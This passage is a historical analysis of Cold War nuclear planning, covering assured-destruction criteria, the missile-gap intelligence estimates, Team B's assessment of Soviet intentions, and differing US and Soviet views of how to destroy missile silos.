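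The critic counted six such assumptions and generously supposed that each was as likely as the expected outcome. The probability of all six coming true together would then be (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, and the critic asked how much insurance anyone should buy against that. It is a good question, but the calculation treats the six as independent. If American intelligence had underestimated Soviet industry or engineering in general, several of the bad assumptions could have come true at once, and the joint probability would be higher.

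McNamara may also have chosen the later standard of destroying 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry because his force could meet it. Even under pessimistic assumptions, 950 to 1,200 Minutemen would have done about that much damage. But in 1964 he asked for the destruction of two-thirds of industry, which doesn't fit this explanation, so the match could be a coincidence.

From 1965, planners considered threats beyond the pessimistic end of the intelligence estimates. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara told Johnson that his staff had given special attention to threats "over and above" those in the official projections. The staff worried most that the Soviet Union might deploy both an effective missile defence and accurate missiles with several warheads at the same time. The Soviet missiles would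 destroy more American missiles in their silos, and the defence would stop more of the survivors. McNamara did not think this likely, but it was within Soviet technical abilities over the next ten years.

A year later McNamara quantified the threat he wanted to hedge against, which he called "unlikely, but possible". The Soviet Union might have 150 large SS-9 missiles by 1973, each with six three-megaton warheads, together with a defence of more than 4,000 interceptors. He estimated that these forces would cost it about $30 billion over five years and raise its spending on strategic forces by some 40 percent. In response, he proposed to keep the number of American missiles fixed and improve what they carried. He recommended the multiple-warhead Poseidon missile for 31 submarines, multiple warheads for 400 Minutemen, and decoys and other aids for getting past the defences. This allowed him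 to hold Minuteman at 1,000 for years while the number of American warheads grew quickly.

The Soviet Union deployed multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s but never built the large missile defence that American planners had prepared for, and a 1972 treaty limited each country to two antimissile sites. The United States went ahead with its precautions anyway. McNamara had reason to start before the evidence was in, because new weapons take years to develop, but Soviet planners then had more American warheads to worry about, whatever their purpose.

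### What Britain and France thought enough

Britain and France wanted to deter the same Soviet leaders with far smaller forces, so they couldn't allow for uncertainty by building many more weapons than they might need. British planners adopted what became known as the Moscow criterion, which required the British force to be able to destroy the Soviet capital on its own. This was expensive because Moscow was the only Soviet city with missile defences, and Britain spent about £1 billion on a programme called Chevaline to get its Polaris warheads past them.

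In 1978 a study led by Antony Duff, a Foreign Office official, and Ronald Mason, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist, set out several versions of unacceptable damage. Britain could aim to destroy the Soviet government's command centres, including bunkers, in and around Moscow. It could cause "breakdown", enough damage to stop a city functioning, in Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities. If it left Moscow out, it could cause breakdown in Leningrad and about nine other cities, or grave damage short of breakdown at about thirty targets.

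All of these fall far below the American standard. According to the Pentagon's 1970 projections, the ten largest Soviet cities held 20 million people, or 8 percent of the population, and a quarter of the country's industry. Even an attack that killed everyone in them would have caused less than half the deaths needed to meet McNamara's criterion.

French strategists such as General Pierre Gallois argued that the damage from retaliation should be in proportion to the stake. The Soviet Union would gain much less from conquering France than from defeating the United States, so a smaller loss should be enough to deter it. The argument usefully tied the threshold to what the attacker wanted. But it also assumed that Soviet leaders would consider France separately, although a war that reached France would very likely have involved West Germany and the United States.

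The Soviet Union attacked none of the three countries, so the outcome can't show which standard was right. The British and French figures also don't prove that the United States could have managed with so small a force, since both countries had American forces behind them and Washington was also trying to protect allies. Still, the three governments faced the same adversary and set requirements that differed several-fold, and each chose one it could afford.

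### What a percentage leaves out

The British option of destroying Soviet command centres at least began from a theory about these particular leaders, that they prized their control of the state. McNamara's percentages had no such theory behind them. He said they would be intolerable to *any* industrialised nation.

Wohlstetter attacked the assured destruction criterion in a 1974 essay that Zarate and Sokolski reprint. He thought it was of doubtful meaning even as a way of measuring forces. Defence analysts had told him that measuring forces was its only purpose, and that it did not describe how the United States would use them. They were right, because McNamara left the existing war plan alone when he adopted the criterion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that plan aimed only 18 percent of American weapons at cities and industry.

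In 1959 he and Rowen had measured the Soviet threshold largely in millions of deaths. By 1974 he was asking what a particular leadership would consider a disaster. He suggested that the Soviet leaders would dread losing a large part of their armed forces, especially along a tense border, because it would leave them "naked" to their enemies. An American force could threaten such losses while killing far fewer civilians.

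He also doubted that anyone would believe the threat against cities. If the Soviet Union attacked an American ally but left American cities intact, destroying Soviet cities in reply would lead to the destruction of American ones. He pointed out that because the destruction would be mutual, it was hardly assured. McNamara's table doesn't account for this problem, and adding warheads doesn't make the threat more believable.

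Wohlstetter's alternative has the same weakness that led McNamara to count cities. Military targets are numerous, and the other side can build more. Wohlstetter replied that retaliation only had to hit enough of them to make the loss unbearable. But somebody would still have to decide how many that was, with the same uncertainty as in counting cities. His view of what Soviet leaders feared was also a guess, though a more specific one than McNamara's.

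Keith Payne, president of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, took the objection further in *How Much is Enough?* (2010). He argued that the whole method presumes a known link between the number of weapons and their effect on an opponent's mind, and that no such link exists. Whether a threat deters depends on the opponent's values, goals, tolerance for risk and way of making decisions, and on whether the message gets through. Planners should therefore ask how much they know about an opponent before they ask how much force is enough. Payne allowed that some of the old assumptions may have been reasonable in the Cold War, when the United States had one main adversary and decades to study it, but he thought them much less safe against the variety of opponents that came later.

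Payne concluded that the United States needs a wide and flexible range of weapons, including accurate, low-yield ones. The objection alone doesn't support that conclusion. If nobody can show whether a given number of weapons will deter, that ignorance might equally support a small force.

Defenders of the criterion can accept much of this and still say that it makes little difference. McNamara wrote in 1965 that the United States "cannot and need not" state precisely how much destruction deterrence required. In 1964 he had calculated that the American missiles already authorised, fired at cities after a Soviet first strike, would kill 105 million people and destroy 78 percent of industry. If the threshold is anywhere between one million and 100 million deaths, that force exceeds it, and studying the Politburo's values more closely would not change what to buy. Payne quotes a stronger version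 of the argument, that ten to one hundred surviving warheads should be more than enough to deter any rational leader from attacking American or allied cities.

Wohlstetter's own arithmetic supports the defenders. The physicist Herbert York had proposed cutting the yield of every American warhead to 12.5 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Wohlstetter objected that about half of this weaker force, if aimed at Soviet civilians, would still promptly kill nearly 100 million of them.

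The defenders seem to have the better case when the threat is a deliberate surprise attack in peacetime. It is hard to imagine a Soviet leadership that cared about its army, its party or its own survival accepting the loss of its two hundred largest cities, which held much of the army, the party and the leadership itself. But a margin of extra damage only covers uncertainty about how much damage is enough. It helps much less against a leader who doubts that the Americans would retaliate, or who thinks in a crisis that they are about to strike first whatever he does.

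## How each side's missiles were miscounted

Planners could not work out how many American weapons would survive a first strike without knowing how many missiles the Soviet Union could fire at them. Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence forecast hundreds more ICBMs than the Soviet Union had, and a few years later it forecast several hundred too few.

The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the Director of Central Intelligence issued on behalf of all American intelligence agencies. The word "estimate" signalled that some of the contents were speculation (Steury 1996). The judgements were legally the director's own, but the intelligence branches of the armed services and the State Department could record disagreement, usually in a footnote.

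In the earlier model, each attacking weapon destroyed half a weapon, so overcounting the rival's force by 100 did fairly little harm. The United States in the late 1950s was more vulnerable than a country in that model, because nearly all its strategic warheads were on roughly 1,500 bombers. American analysts thought 100 Soviet ICBMs could destroy almost all the bombers' bases. By that estimate, each missile would have destroyed about fifteen bombers if they were still on the ground.

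### The forecasts and the launchers

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Late that year, US estimators wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a declassified CIA history that compares the later forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

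| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of main range | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of main range | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
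| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |

The June 1961 estimate for mid-1961 described the month in which it was written, yet its main figure was more than ten times too high. On 21 September the estimators cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers and said it would not rise much in the coming months. The new figure was still too high, but it ended the supposed missile gap.

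Counts of the actual Soviet force differ slightly. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* lists two Soviet ICBMs deployed at the end of 1960, while the CIA history gives four launchers. By either count, the United States was never behind, having put its first ICBM, Atlas, into service in September 1959.

Early in 1957, before the alarm over a missile gap, the CIA made one of the best forecasts of Soviet missile strength. It expected the Soviet Union to have one or a few usable ICBMs in 1961, according to the historian John Prados on a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

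### Where the 500 came from

The figure of 500 started out as a number of bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying past. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviet Union must have about twice that many, and the 1956 estimate forecast 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the attachés had apparently seen the same ten aircraft several times, in different formations. (The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose chapter on the missile gap Bird and Bird also reprint, regards this as unconfirmed.)

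The air show only seemed to confirm a calculation the analysts had already made. They had estimated the floor space of the Bison factory from old German aerial photographs. They then assumed that the factory ran two shifts and would become more efficient at the same rate as American aircraft companies, and that the Soviet Union would build a second one. Their estimate of about 500 bombers also matched the number that, according to American targeting studies, the Soviet Union would need to hit what the analysts thought were its intended targets.

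CIA economists found the flaw in the Air Force's bomber estimate by reading the tail numbers on photographed Bisons. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none in between. The economists concluded that the factory was building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small to overturn everything else they knew.

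Sputnik ended this argument. The estimators could now give up their bomber estimate without changing their minds about what the Soviet Union wanted, since the Soviets could be pursuing the same goal with missiles. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. The match might be a coincidence, but nobody had solid evidence for 500 missiles.

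### Evidence, boasts and budgets

For most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no agent with access to the Soviet missile programmes. U-2 spy planes photographed the main test ranges but missed most of the places where the Soviet Union might deploy missiles. Analysts could track test flights by radar and by intercepting the missiles' radio signals, but there were surprisingly few flights. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. The panel no longer believed the Soviet Union was running a crash programme, but still thought it might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

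In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, used the experience of American contractors to estimate that building a 500-missile force would have required hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. Nobody could find any sign of them. The Air Force answered that the evidence lay in the parts of the Soviet Union the U-2 had not covered. After Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 in May 1960, there were no more flights to check this claim.

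Such poor evidence explains why the forecasts could be far wrong, but not why nearly all of them were too high, since analysts who know very little would be expected to guess too low some of the time.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave American analysts one reason to guess high. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, a claim CIA analysts accepted that June. In November he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the number of missiles "wasn't so important", according to the Arms Control Association, because what counted was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The forecast of 500 came before his most specific boasts, however, so they can't have produced it.

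Budgets influenced the estimates too. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would own, and Air Force forecasts were usually the highest. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, took Thomas Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile. He told Dulles that CIA staff were misleading him and that the Soviet Union had carried out many more ICBM tests than the six the agency had counted.

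The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, because money spent on Air Force missiles would not go to them. Their forecasts were the closest to the truth, but Kaplan said on the JFK Library panel that few people took them seriously because their motive was obvious. Even their August 1960 forecast of 200 ICBMs by mid-1963 was more than twice the real number. The CIA, which was not competing for missile funding, expected 400. Service interests explain much of the spread between the forecasts, but something else must have pushed all of them upwards.

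### From what Moscow could build to what it would build

The miscounting arose partly because readers took a possible Soviet force for a probable one. In their March 1957 estimate on guided missiles, the analysts gave the earliest probable date for each weapon and warned that their production figures represented "only a possible Soviet program". But politicians compared such figures with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates would now cover what the Soviet Union would probably do. The analysts used this approach in their February 1960 estimate and still forecast at least 140 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961.

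To predict what the Soviet Union would probably do, the analysts inferred what it wanted from the list of American targets. In *National Intelligence Estimate*, a text from this series published by the Office of the Historian, they reasoned that the Soviet ICBM programme "must be based on" a Soviet forecast of the targets it would have to destroy. This made sense if Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy the American bomber force as soon as possible and thought their first ICBM was good enough to do so.

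Soviet leaders didn't think the missile Americans called the SS-6 was good enough to deploy widely. It flew reliably, but it was twice the size of the American Atlas, needed enormous support facilities, and used super-cold fuel that could not stay on board for long. The Soviet Union therefore built only four launchers for it and waited for a smaller successor, the SS-7. American analysts took continued tests of the SS-6 as the best evidence that deployment was coming, although the same rocket also launched Soviet spacecraft.

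The historian Timothy Naftali, who has studied the Soviet leadership's records, told the JFK Library audience that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers. He would cut conventional forces, put his military investment into missiles that would take years to develop, and bluff in the meantime. According to Naftali, those who expected a huge missile force reasoned that the Soviet Union hated the United States and would build missiles day and night, and that nobody could show that it lacked the capacity.

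### The same evidence in London

British intelligence forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American intelligence did, even though both worked from very similar raw material, some of it probably identical. The British forecasts were better largely because British analysts started from different assumptions.

For most of the same period, the British forecast Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles rather badly, although those were the missiles that could reach Britain from Soviet territory, so they did not simply have better judgement. An assumption that happened to fit one Soviet programme did not help with another, and neither country had enough data for its analysts to tell which of their assumptions were wrong. Washington had the same problem on a smaller scale. In August 1960 the American services were reading much the same reports, but their forecasts for mid-1963 ranged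 from 200 to 700.

The British comparison is good evidence that assumptions caused much of the American error, but it does little to show that anyone knew how to choose the right ones. Better assumptions might have lowered the forecast from 500 to 100, but they probably could not have supported a confident forecast of four.

### What the satellites could settle

In August 1960 an American CORONA satellite sent back its first film, which had more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced, although the pictures were less sharp. Coverage mattered more than sharpness. One good photograph can prove that a missile base exists, but analysts need pictures of most of the possible sites to show that there are only a few bases.

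By September 1961 the Americans had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were likely, and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. A hypothetical example shows why this was persuasive evidence that there were few complexes. If the Soviet Union had built 20 complexes, scattered at random, and satellites had photographed exactly half the likely area, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 2 percent. With 40 complexes, it would have been less than one in a million.

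Other evidence made the low count easier to believe. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. CIA analysts also worked out that a new type of ICBM had exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam in October 1960, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Since the Soviet Union was already testing a better missile, it had a good reason not to deploy many of the old ones.

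Some Air Force officers resisted lower estimates of Soviet missiles for years. Kaplan described briefings in which they showed a photograph of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggested that it might contain an ICBM. Nobody could see inside the tower, but a usable missile would have needed supplies and a link to its commanders, and the photographs showed nothing around the tower.

Satellite photographs could not show what the Soviets had decided to build but not yet started. Prados compared the problem to counting a city's railway carriages, which is possible for those running today but not for those that officials will decide to buy ten years from now. In 1963 the estimators wrote that they were unlikely to learn directly of new Soviet decisions about missile forces, and that construction might not reveal them for a year or more. Penkovsky had warned in 1961 that the picture would be different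 in two or three years.

Once the count was settled, American officials announced in autumn 1961 that the United States was ahead. This ended the bluff Khrushchev had been using to hide a real weakness. Naftali believes this pushed him into the aggressive policy of 1962 that ended in the Cuban missile crisis. Estimators at the time also linked the missiles in Cuba to his search for a quick way to improve the Soviet position.

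### Too few missiles in the 1960s

By 1963 the estimators thought the Soviet Union had given up on superiority, which would have taken thousands of missiles. They thought it might have considered rough parity, but they saw no sign that it was trying to match American numbers. They repeated this judgement in April 1964, reasoning that Soviet leaders knew the United States would detect a large build-up and match or exceed it, and that the Soviet economy was already under strain. Both estimates appear in CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*.

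The Soviet Union then built about as fast as the pessimists had once feared. By Norris and Cochran's count, it had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963 and 1,361 at the end of 1970. In 1965 it had 463 ICBMs, bombers and submarine missile tubes combined, so it must have added at least 900 ICBMs in the next five years. As a loose check, the Pentagon's published figures put the Soviet strategic force at 1,800 warheads at the end of 1970. That is fewer than Norris and Cochran's 2,216, but enough for 1,361 ICBMs with one warhead each and a few hundred weapons on bombers and submarines.

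McNamara's projection for 1971 was at least a third too low, but the Air Force had predicted far too many missiles. In its dissent of June 1961, it predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 ICBMs in mid-1966. By mid-1963 its prediction was already six times too high, and the Soviet Union did not pass 1,450 until 1971, so the later rise hardly vindicates the Air Force's forecasting.

The April 1964 judgement may well have been true when the analysts made it. They wrote only that the Soviet Union was not "presently" trying to match American numbers, and that a change of leaders could alter policy. That October, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, and the new leadership abandoned his restraint on military spending. According to the CIA history, the estimators failed to see what sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or overtake the American missile force. Their forecasts were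 better for the near future, when construction was already visible, than for several years ahead. Memories of the missile gap may also have made analysts reluctant to forecast launchers that nobody had yet photographed.

In "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?" Wohlstetter argued that official American forecasts in the 1960s were too low, and too consistently so for chance to be a good explanation. He thought this undermined the usual story of the arms race, in which exaggerated American estimates drive the build-up. The CIA history also finds that the forecasts were too low. It puts the shortfall at about the same number of launchers as the earlier overestimate, but at a much smaller share of the Soviet force.

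Those who believe inflated counts of Soviet missiles drove American purchases can object that forecasts from the 1960s mostly leave out the missile gap. McNamara's plan already had 1,000 Minutemen in 1961, and if fear of the gap helped produce that number, later underestimates can't cancel its effect. But American officials knew by the end of 1961 that there was no gap, and they bought the missiles anyway. According to Naftali, when Kennedy asked McNamara why they still needed so many, he was told that a new Soviet programme might put the United States behind in four years and that taking the risk would be politically dangerous. This supports Wohlstetter's view that inflated counts did not drive the purchases, although it also shows that American planners were building against a Soviet force that did not exist.

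Forecasters can also underestimate the number of missiles while overestimating what they can do. The large Soviet missile defence that worried McNamara's staff, for instance, never appeared. Wohlstetter's comparison is convincing about launchers, but to show that Americans underestimated the Soviet threat as a whole, he would also have needed to compare forecasts of accuracy, warheads and defences with what the Soviet Union deployed.

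### Which mistakes were mirror-imaging

The analysts were mirror-imaging when they assumed that a Moscow bomber factory would run two shifts and improve at an American rate. They probably did it again when they expected the Soviet Union to deploy its first ICBM in large numbers because the missile worked. The United States was deploying Atlas while better missiles were still in development, and few analysts seem to have considered that another government might prefer to wait for better ones.

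But Inlow also used American experience to estimate how many construction workers a large missile force would need, and this led him towards the right answer. Launch sites need concrete, workers and transport in any country. Leaders have much more freedom in deciding whether to build the sites, so American experience was a worse guide to that decision.

The Air Force's highest forecasts came from nearly the opposite assumption. In his dissent from the February 1960 estimate, Major General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, argued that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, not just deterrence. The rest of the intelligence community expected cost and risk to restrain Soviet leaders, as they would have restrained an American government, and on this point it was closer to the truth.

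A few years later, similar reasoning helped produce the forecasts that were too low. The 1964 estimators expected Soviet leaders to weigh missiles against economic growth and to avoid a race they would probably lose. That looks like mirror-imaging, a criticism that an outside panel called Team B made of the CIA's estimates more generally in 1976. But the 1964 analysts also had Soviet evidence, since Khrushchev had just cut the published defence budget and moved resources into the chemical industry. Their main mistake was to expect his policy to continue after he left power.

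Soviet leaders could count American missiles much more easily. American estimators thought that Soviet planners could judge American programmes fairly accurately from newspapers and other open sources. Prados added that the Soviet Union had a spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, an Army officer named William Whalen, who had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. Khrushchev could therefore learn roughly how many missiles the Americans thought he had. He hoped that claiming missiles he did not have would make the Americans more cautious, but the bluff encouraged them to build more missiles of their own.

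## How each side read its own reasoning into the other

By the mid-1970s, satellites had largely settled how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had, and American analysts argued instead about what it wanted them for. The same missiles could belong to a government that only wanted to deter an attack or to one that expected to fight and win a nuclear war. Some analysts accused the others of assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans. After the Cold War, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compared the analysts' arguments with interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, and concluded that the accusers had made the same mistake.

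### Team B's charge

In 1976 critics on a presidential advisory board thought the official estimates were too complacent. George Bush, the Director of Central Intelligence, agreed to let a panel of outsiders see the same secret data and write a rival assessment. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel, which became known as Team B. Its members were chosen because they were known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the government's analysts.

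In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B called mirror-imaging perhaps the gravest cause of American misunderstanding. The estimators relied mainly on satellites and other technical sources, which could show weapons but not purposes, and Team B thought the estimators had filled the gap with American assumptions. Most Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as useful only as a threat. The estimators assumed that Soviet leaders felt the same, and treated deterring a war and being able to fight one as alternatives. Team B argued that the two went together in Soviet thinking, because the best way to paralyse American forces was to ensure that any nuclear exchange would end in the Soviet Union's favour.

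As evidence, Team B cited Soviet military doctrine and the scale of Soviet programmes, including civil defence and hardened command posts. It also thought Moscow was taking greater risks, pointing to the Soviet threat to intervene alone in the 1973 Middle East war and later Soviet involvement in Angola. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders had apparently decided that "nuclear war could be fought and won", and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. In *Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986), recorded for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Pipes claimed more broadly that the Soviet Union strove for "global hegemony" and used military force as one means among several.

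Team B was right that technical data can't reveal purposes, but this limit also weakened its own case. A hardened command post is as useful to a government that expects an attack as to one that plans to strike first. To show that Soviet leaders expected to win, Team B had to know which Soviet writings reflected their beliefs.

### Garthoff, Ermarth and Snyder

Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He held that Soviet leaders regarded mutual deterrence as basically stable and the best way to avoid nuclear war, and that the political leadership had stopped seeking superiority. According to Hines, Garthoff based his view that Moscow accepted mutual vulnerability mainly on open publications and conversations with Soviet diplomats. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev also declared several times that a nuclear war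 would be "unwinnable", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. But diplomats and party leaders had an obvious reason to sound reassuring.

Fritz Ermarth, a strategic analyst who worked for the CIA and the National Security Council, took a middle position in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* (1978). He thought Soviet planners did not want to start a nuclear war but, if deterrence failed, wanted some prospect of surviving as a nation and defeating the main enemy in a meaningful way. In his view, they also believed that striving for this would help prevent war. Ermarth called for a systematic comparison of the two countries' doctrines, partly so that Americans would work out what they themselves believed.

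Jack Snyder applied a similar idea to limited nuclear war in *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a study for RAND. A strategic culture is a set of habits of thought about force that a country's leaders and soldiers get from its history and institutions. Some American planners hoped that if war came, both sides would fire a few carefully chosen weapons and hold back the rest. Snyder argued that this plan clashed with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not observe the limits the Americans had in mind. He added that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs can change, though slowly, and that the pressures of a crisis might matter as much as doctrine. Team B had made no such allowances when it inferred Soviet aims from Soviet doctrine.

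### What Soviet testimony supports

Hines's interviews support parts of each argument. Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the Chief of the General Staff on doctrine, and Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst, both said the Soviet Union had sought superiority. Soviet planners never thought their own vulnerability was desirable, and they saw no contradiction between deterring a war and preparing to fight one. Team B was right on these points. Garthoff was wrong to think Soviet planners considered the balance stable, because they expected new technology to keep upsetting it. They estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

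But the interviews contradict Team B on whether Soviet leaders expected to win. Tsygichko said the General Staff never defined victory in a nuclear war. In 1968 the head of the leading Soviet missile institute presented models showing that the Soviet Union could not win whether it struck first or second. In a 1972 exercise, officers showed Brezhnev the results of a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to press a button to retaliate. Danilevich remembered him pale and trembling, asking repeatedly whether it was really only an exercise. The interviewees described superiority mainly as a way to be safer.

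Former Soviet officials had reason to remember themselves as sober and peaceable, but they also made less flattering admissions about superiority, which makes the rest of their testimony somewhat easier to believe. Some of their testimony also helps explain Team B's conclusion. The regime's ideology required nuclear war to be winnable in theory, and officials suppressed or softened studies of its likely effects. Ermarth seems to have come closest to the truth, since Soviet planners did prepare to fight if deterrence failed, though they had little confidence in the result.

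Snyder's argument also holds up fairly well, including his warning that beliefs can change. The Soviet General Staff disliked the idea of limited nuclear war but began studying it in the early 1970s because James Schlesinger, the American Secretary of Defense, kept discussing it in public. By 1982 it had apparently accepted limited use within Europe. It kept this secret because Soviet planners wanted the Americans to believe that any nuclear attack would bring an immediate and massive reply. The public doctrine was therefore a threat, and Americans who read it as a prediction of what Soviet leaders would do were mistaken.

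Team B's forecasts about weapons were less accurate. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff found that their errors always overstated the threat. For example, Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also expected a mobile missile defence that the Soviet Union never fielded. When American intelligence found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, Team B took the lack of evidence as a reason for concern.

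Analysts who inferred Soviet aims from the number of missiles were also mirror-imaging, although many of them would have denied it. They assumed that the Soviet armed forces decided what they needed and industry supplied it, roughly as in the United States. Hines found that industry often delivered weapons the armed forces had not asked for. In one case the director of a missile factory asked Dmitrii Ustinov, the defence minister, to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?" and Ustinov took them. Some American analysts thought such surpluses were a reserve for reloading silos during a long nuclear war. Hines concedes that nobody in Washington could reasonably have known how much power the factories had.

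### The posture the critics wanted at home

Hines had worked among American defence analysts in the 1980s, and he thought the people who complained most about mirror-imaging were the worst offenders. Many of them believed that the United States relied too heavily on deterrence and should prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war. Saying so openly would have alarmed the American public and given Soviet propagandists material to use. Arguing about the Soviet Union was safer, so they described a Soviet strategy with everything they thought the American one lacked.

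A senior strategist who had helped to portray the Soviets this way in National Intelligence Estimates admitted to Hines that his enthusiasm for the portrayal had been increased by frustration with American "dreamers", who refused to think about fighting a nuclear war. Hines also heard intelligence officers say admiringly that the Soviets had "more hair on their chests" than American leaders. He read Team B's summary as a thinly disguised set of recommendations for the United States.

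Hines found the same habit among their opponents. Analysts who wanted the United States to rely on deterrence alone tended to conclude that the Soviet Union relied on it too, and they explained its build-up as a response to better American weapons.

The charge against a whole school of analysts rests on little evidence beyond one unnamed strategist's confession and Hines's memories of meetings. Hines had also argued against these analysts at the time, and he admits that in doing so he overstated Soviet readiness for a conventional attack, which he did not believe Moscow was planning. And the analysts might have wanted to copy a Soviet strategy because it really existed. But the charge fits the pattern of Team B's mistakes. Team B credited Soviet leaders with a confidence about nuclear war that Brezhnev plainly lacked, and with a unity of purpose that Ustinov's dealings with his factories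 hardly suggest.

### Generals, old texts and translations

The way each country wrote about nuclear war made the two look more different than they were. In the Soviet Union, generals wrote about it, because the system regarded war as their business. In the United States, the political scientists and lawyers who got most of the attention wrote about preventing war, while the Strategic Air Command kept its war plans secret. Americans therefore compared Soviet military writing on how to fight a nuclear war with American civilian writing on how to prevent one. It would have been fairer to compare the Soviet writing with the American war plan, which aimed most of its weapons at targets other than cities and industry.

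Some analysts in the early 1980s also quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as current doctrine. Hines thought an old statement could disprove a claim that the Soviets had never held a view, but could not show that they still held it. Soviet doctrine had changed a good deal, and forces and doctrine had changed at different speeds. For example, Soviet leaders accepted launch under attack in principle in 1969, but they lacked fast enough warning and communications to carry it out until 1979. It seems to have entered their formal war plans only around 1981.

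Soviet leaders also disagreed with one another. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, signed the 1969 decision to build forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. But he preferred large numbers of vulnerable missiles, which made sense mainly for striking first, and he delayed the programmes to protect them. An analyst who assumed that Soviet leaders agreed on a single policy could find authentic evidence for either one and dismiss evidence for the other as propaganda.

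Translators added to the misunderstanding. Some Americans translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting", which had no equivalent in Soviet usage. Soviet translators usually rendered American "deterrence" as *ustrashenie*, which means frightening or intimidation, but when the word referred to Soviet policy they used *sderzhivanie*, which means restraint. An American official who tried to reassure Moscow by saying that his country relied on deterrence could therefore appear in Russian to be announcing a policy of intimidation.

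Each Russian word describes part of deterrence, which restrains a rival by frightening it. The distortion came from using a different word for each country. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the missile forces' research institute, told Hines that Soviet military experts used neither word for their own doctrine. They spoke of "not allowing" the United States to believe it could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. That is deterrence by any ordinary definition, but an American who searched Soviet military writings for the word could easily have concluded that the idea was missing.

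### Air bursts and ground bursts

Each side also misread the other's missile silos. The two countries disagreed about whether a warhead aimed at a silo should explode in the air or on the ground, because they had different ideas of what it meant to destroy one.

Between 1964 and 1966 the Soviet General Staff tested silos built like its own, with real missiles inside, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Engineers set off conventional explosives in the ground, from 20 metres to more than a kilometre away, to imitate nuclear ground bursts. Tsygichko, who took part, said that silo doors often jammed even when the explosion was distant. In some kinds of ground, a shock from a kilometre away could push the whole silo three metres out of the earth. In models he built from earlier nuclear test data, an air burst was only 15 to 25 percent as effective as a ground burst of the same yield at the same distance.

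Soviet planners counted a missile as destroyed if its crew could not launch it within a set number of hours and hit the target. A jammed silo door or a disturbed guidance system was enough. American planners wanted permanent damage that a satellite could see, so they aimed to demolish the door, and air bursts did this better.

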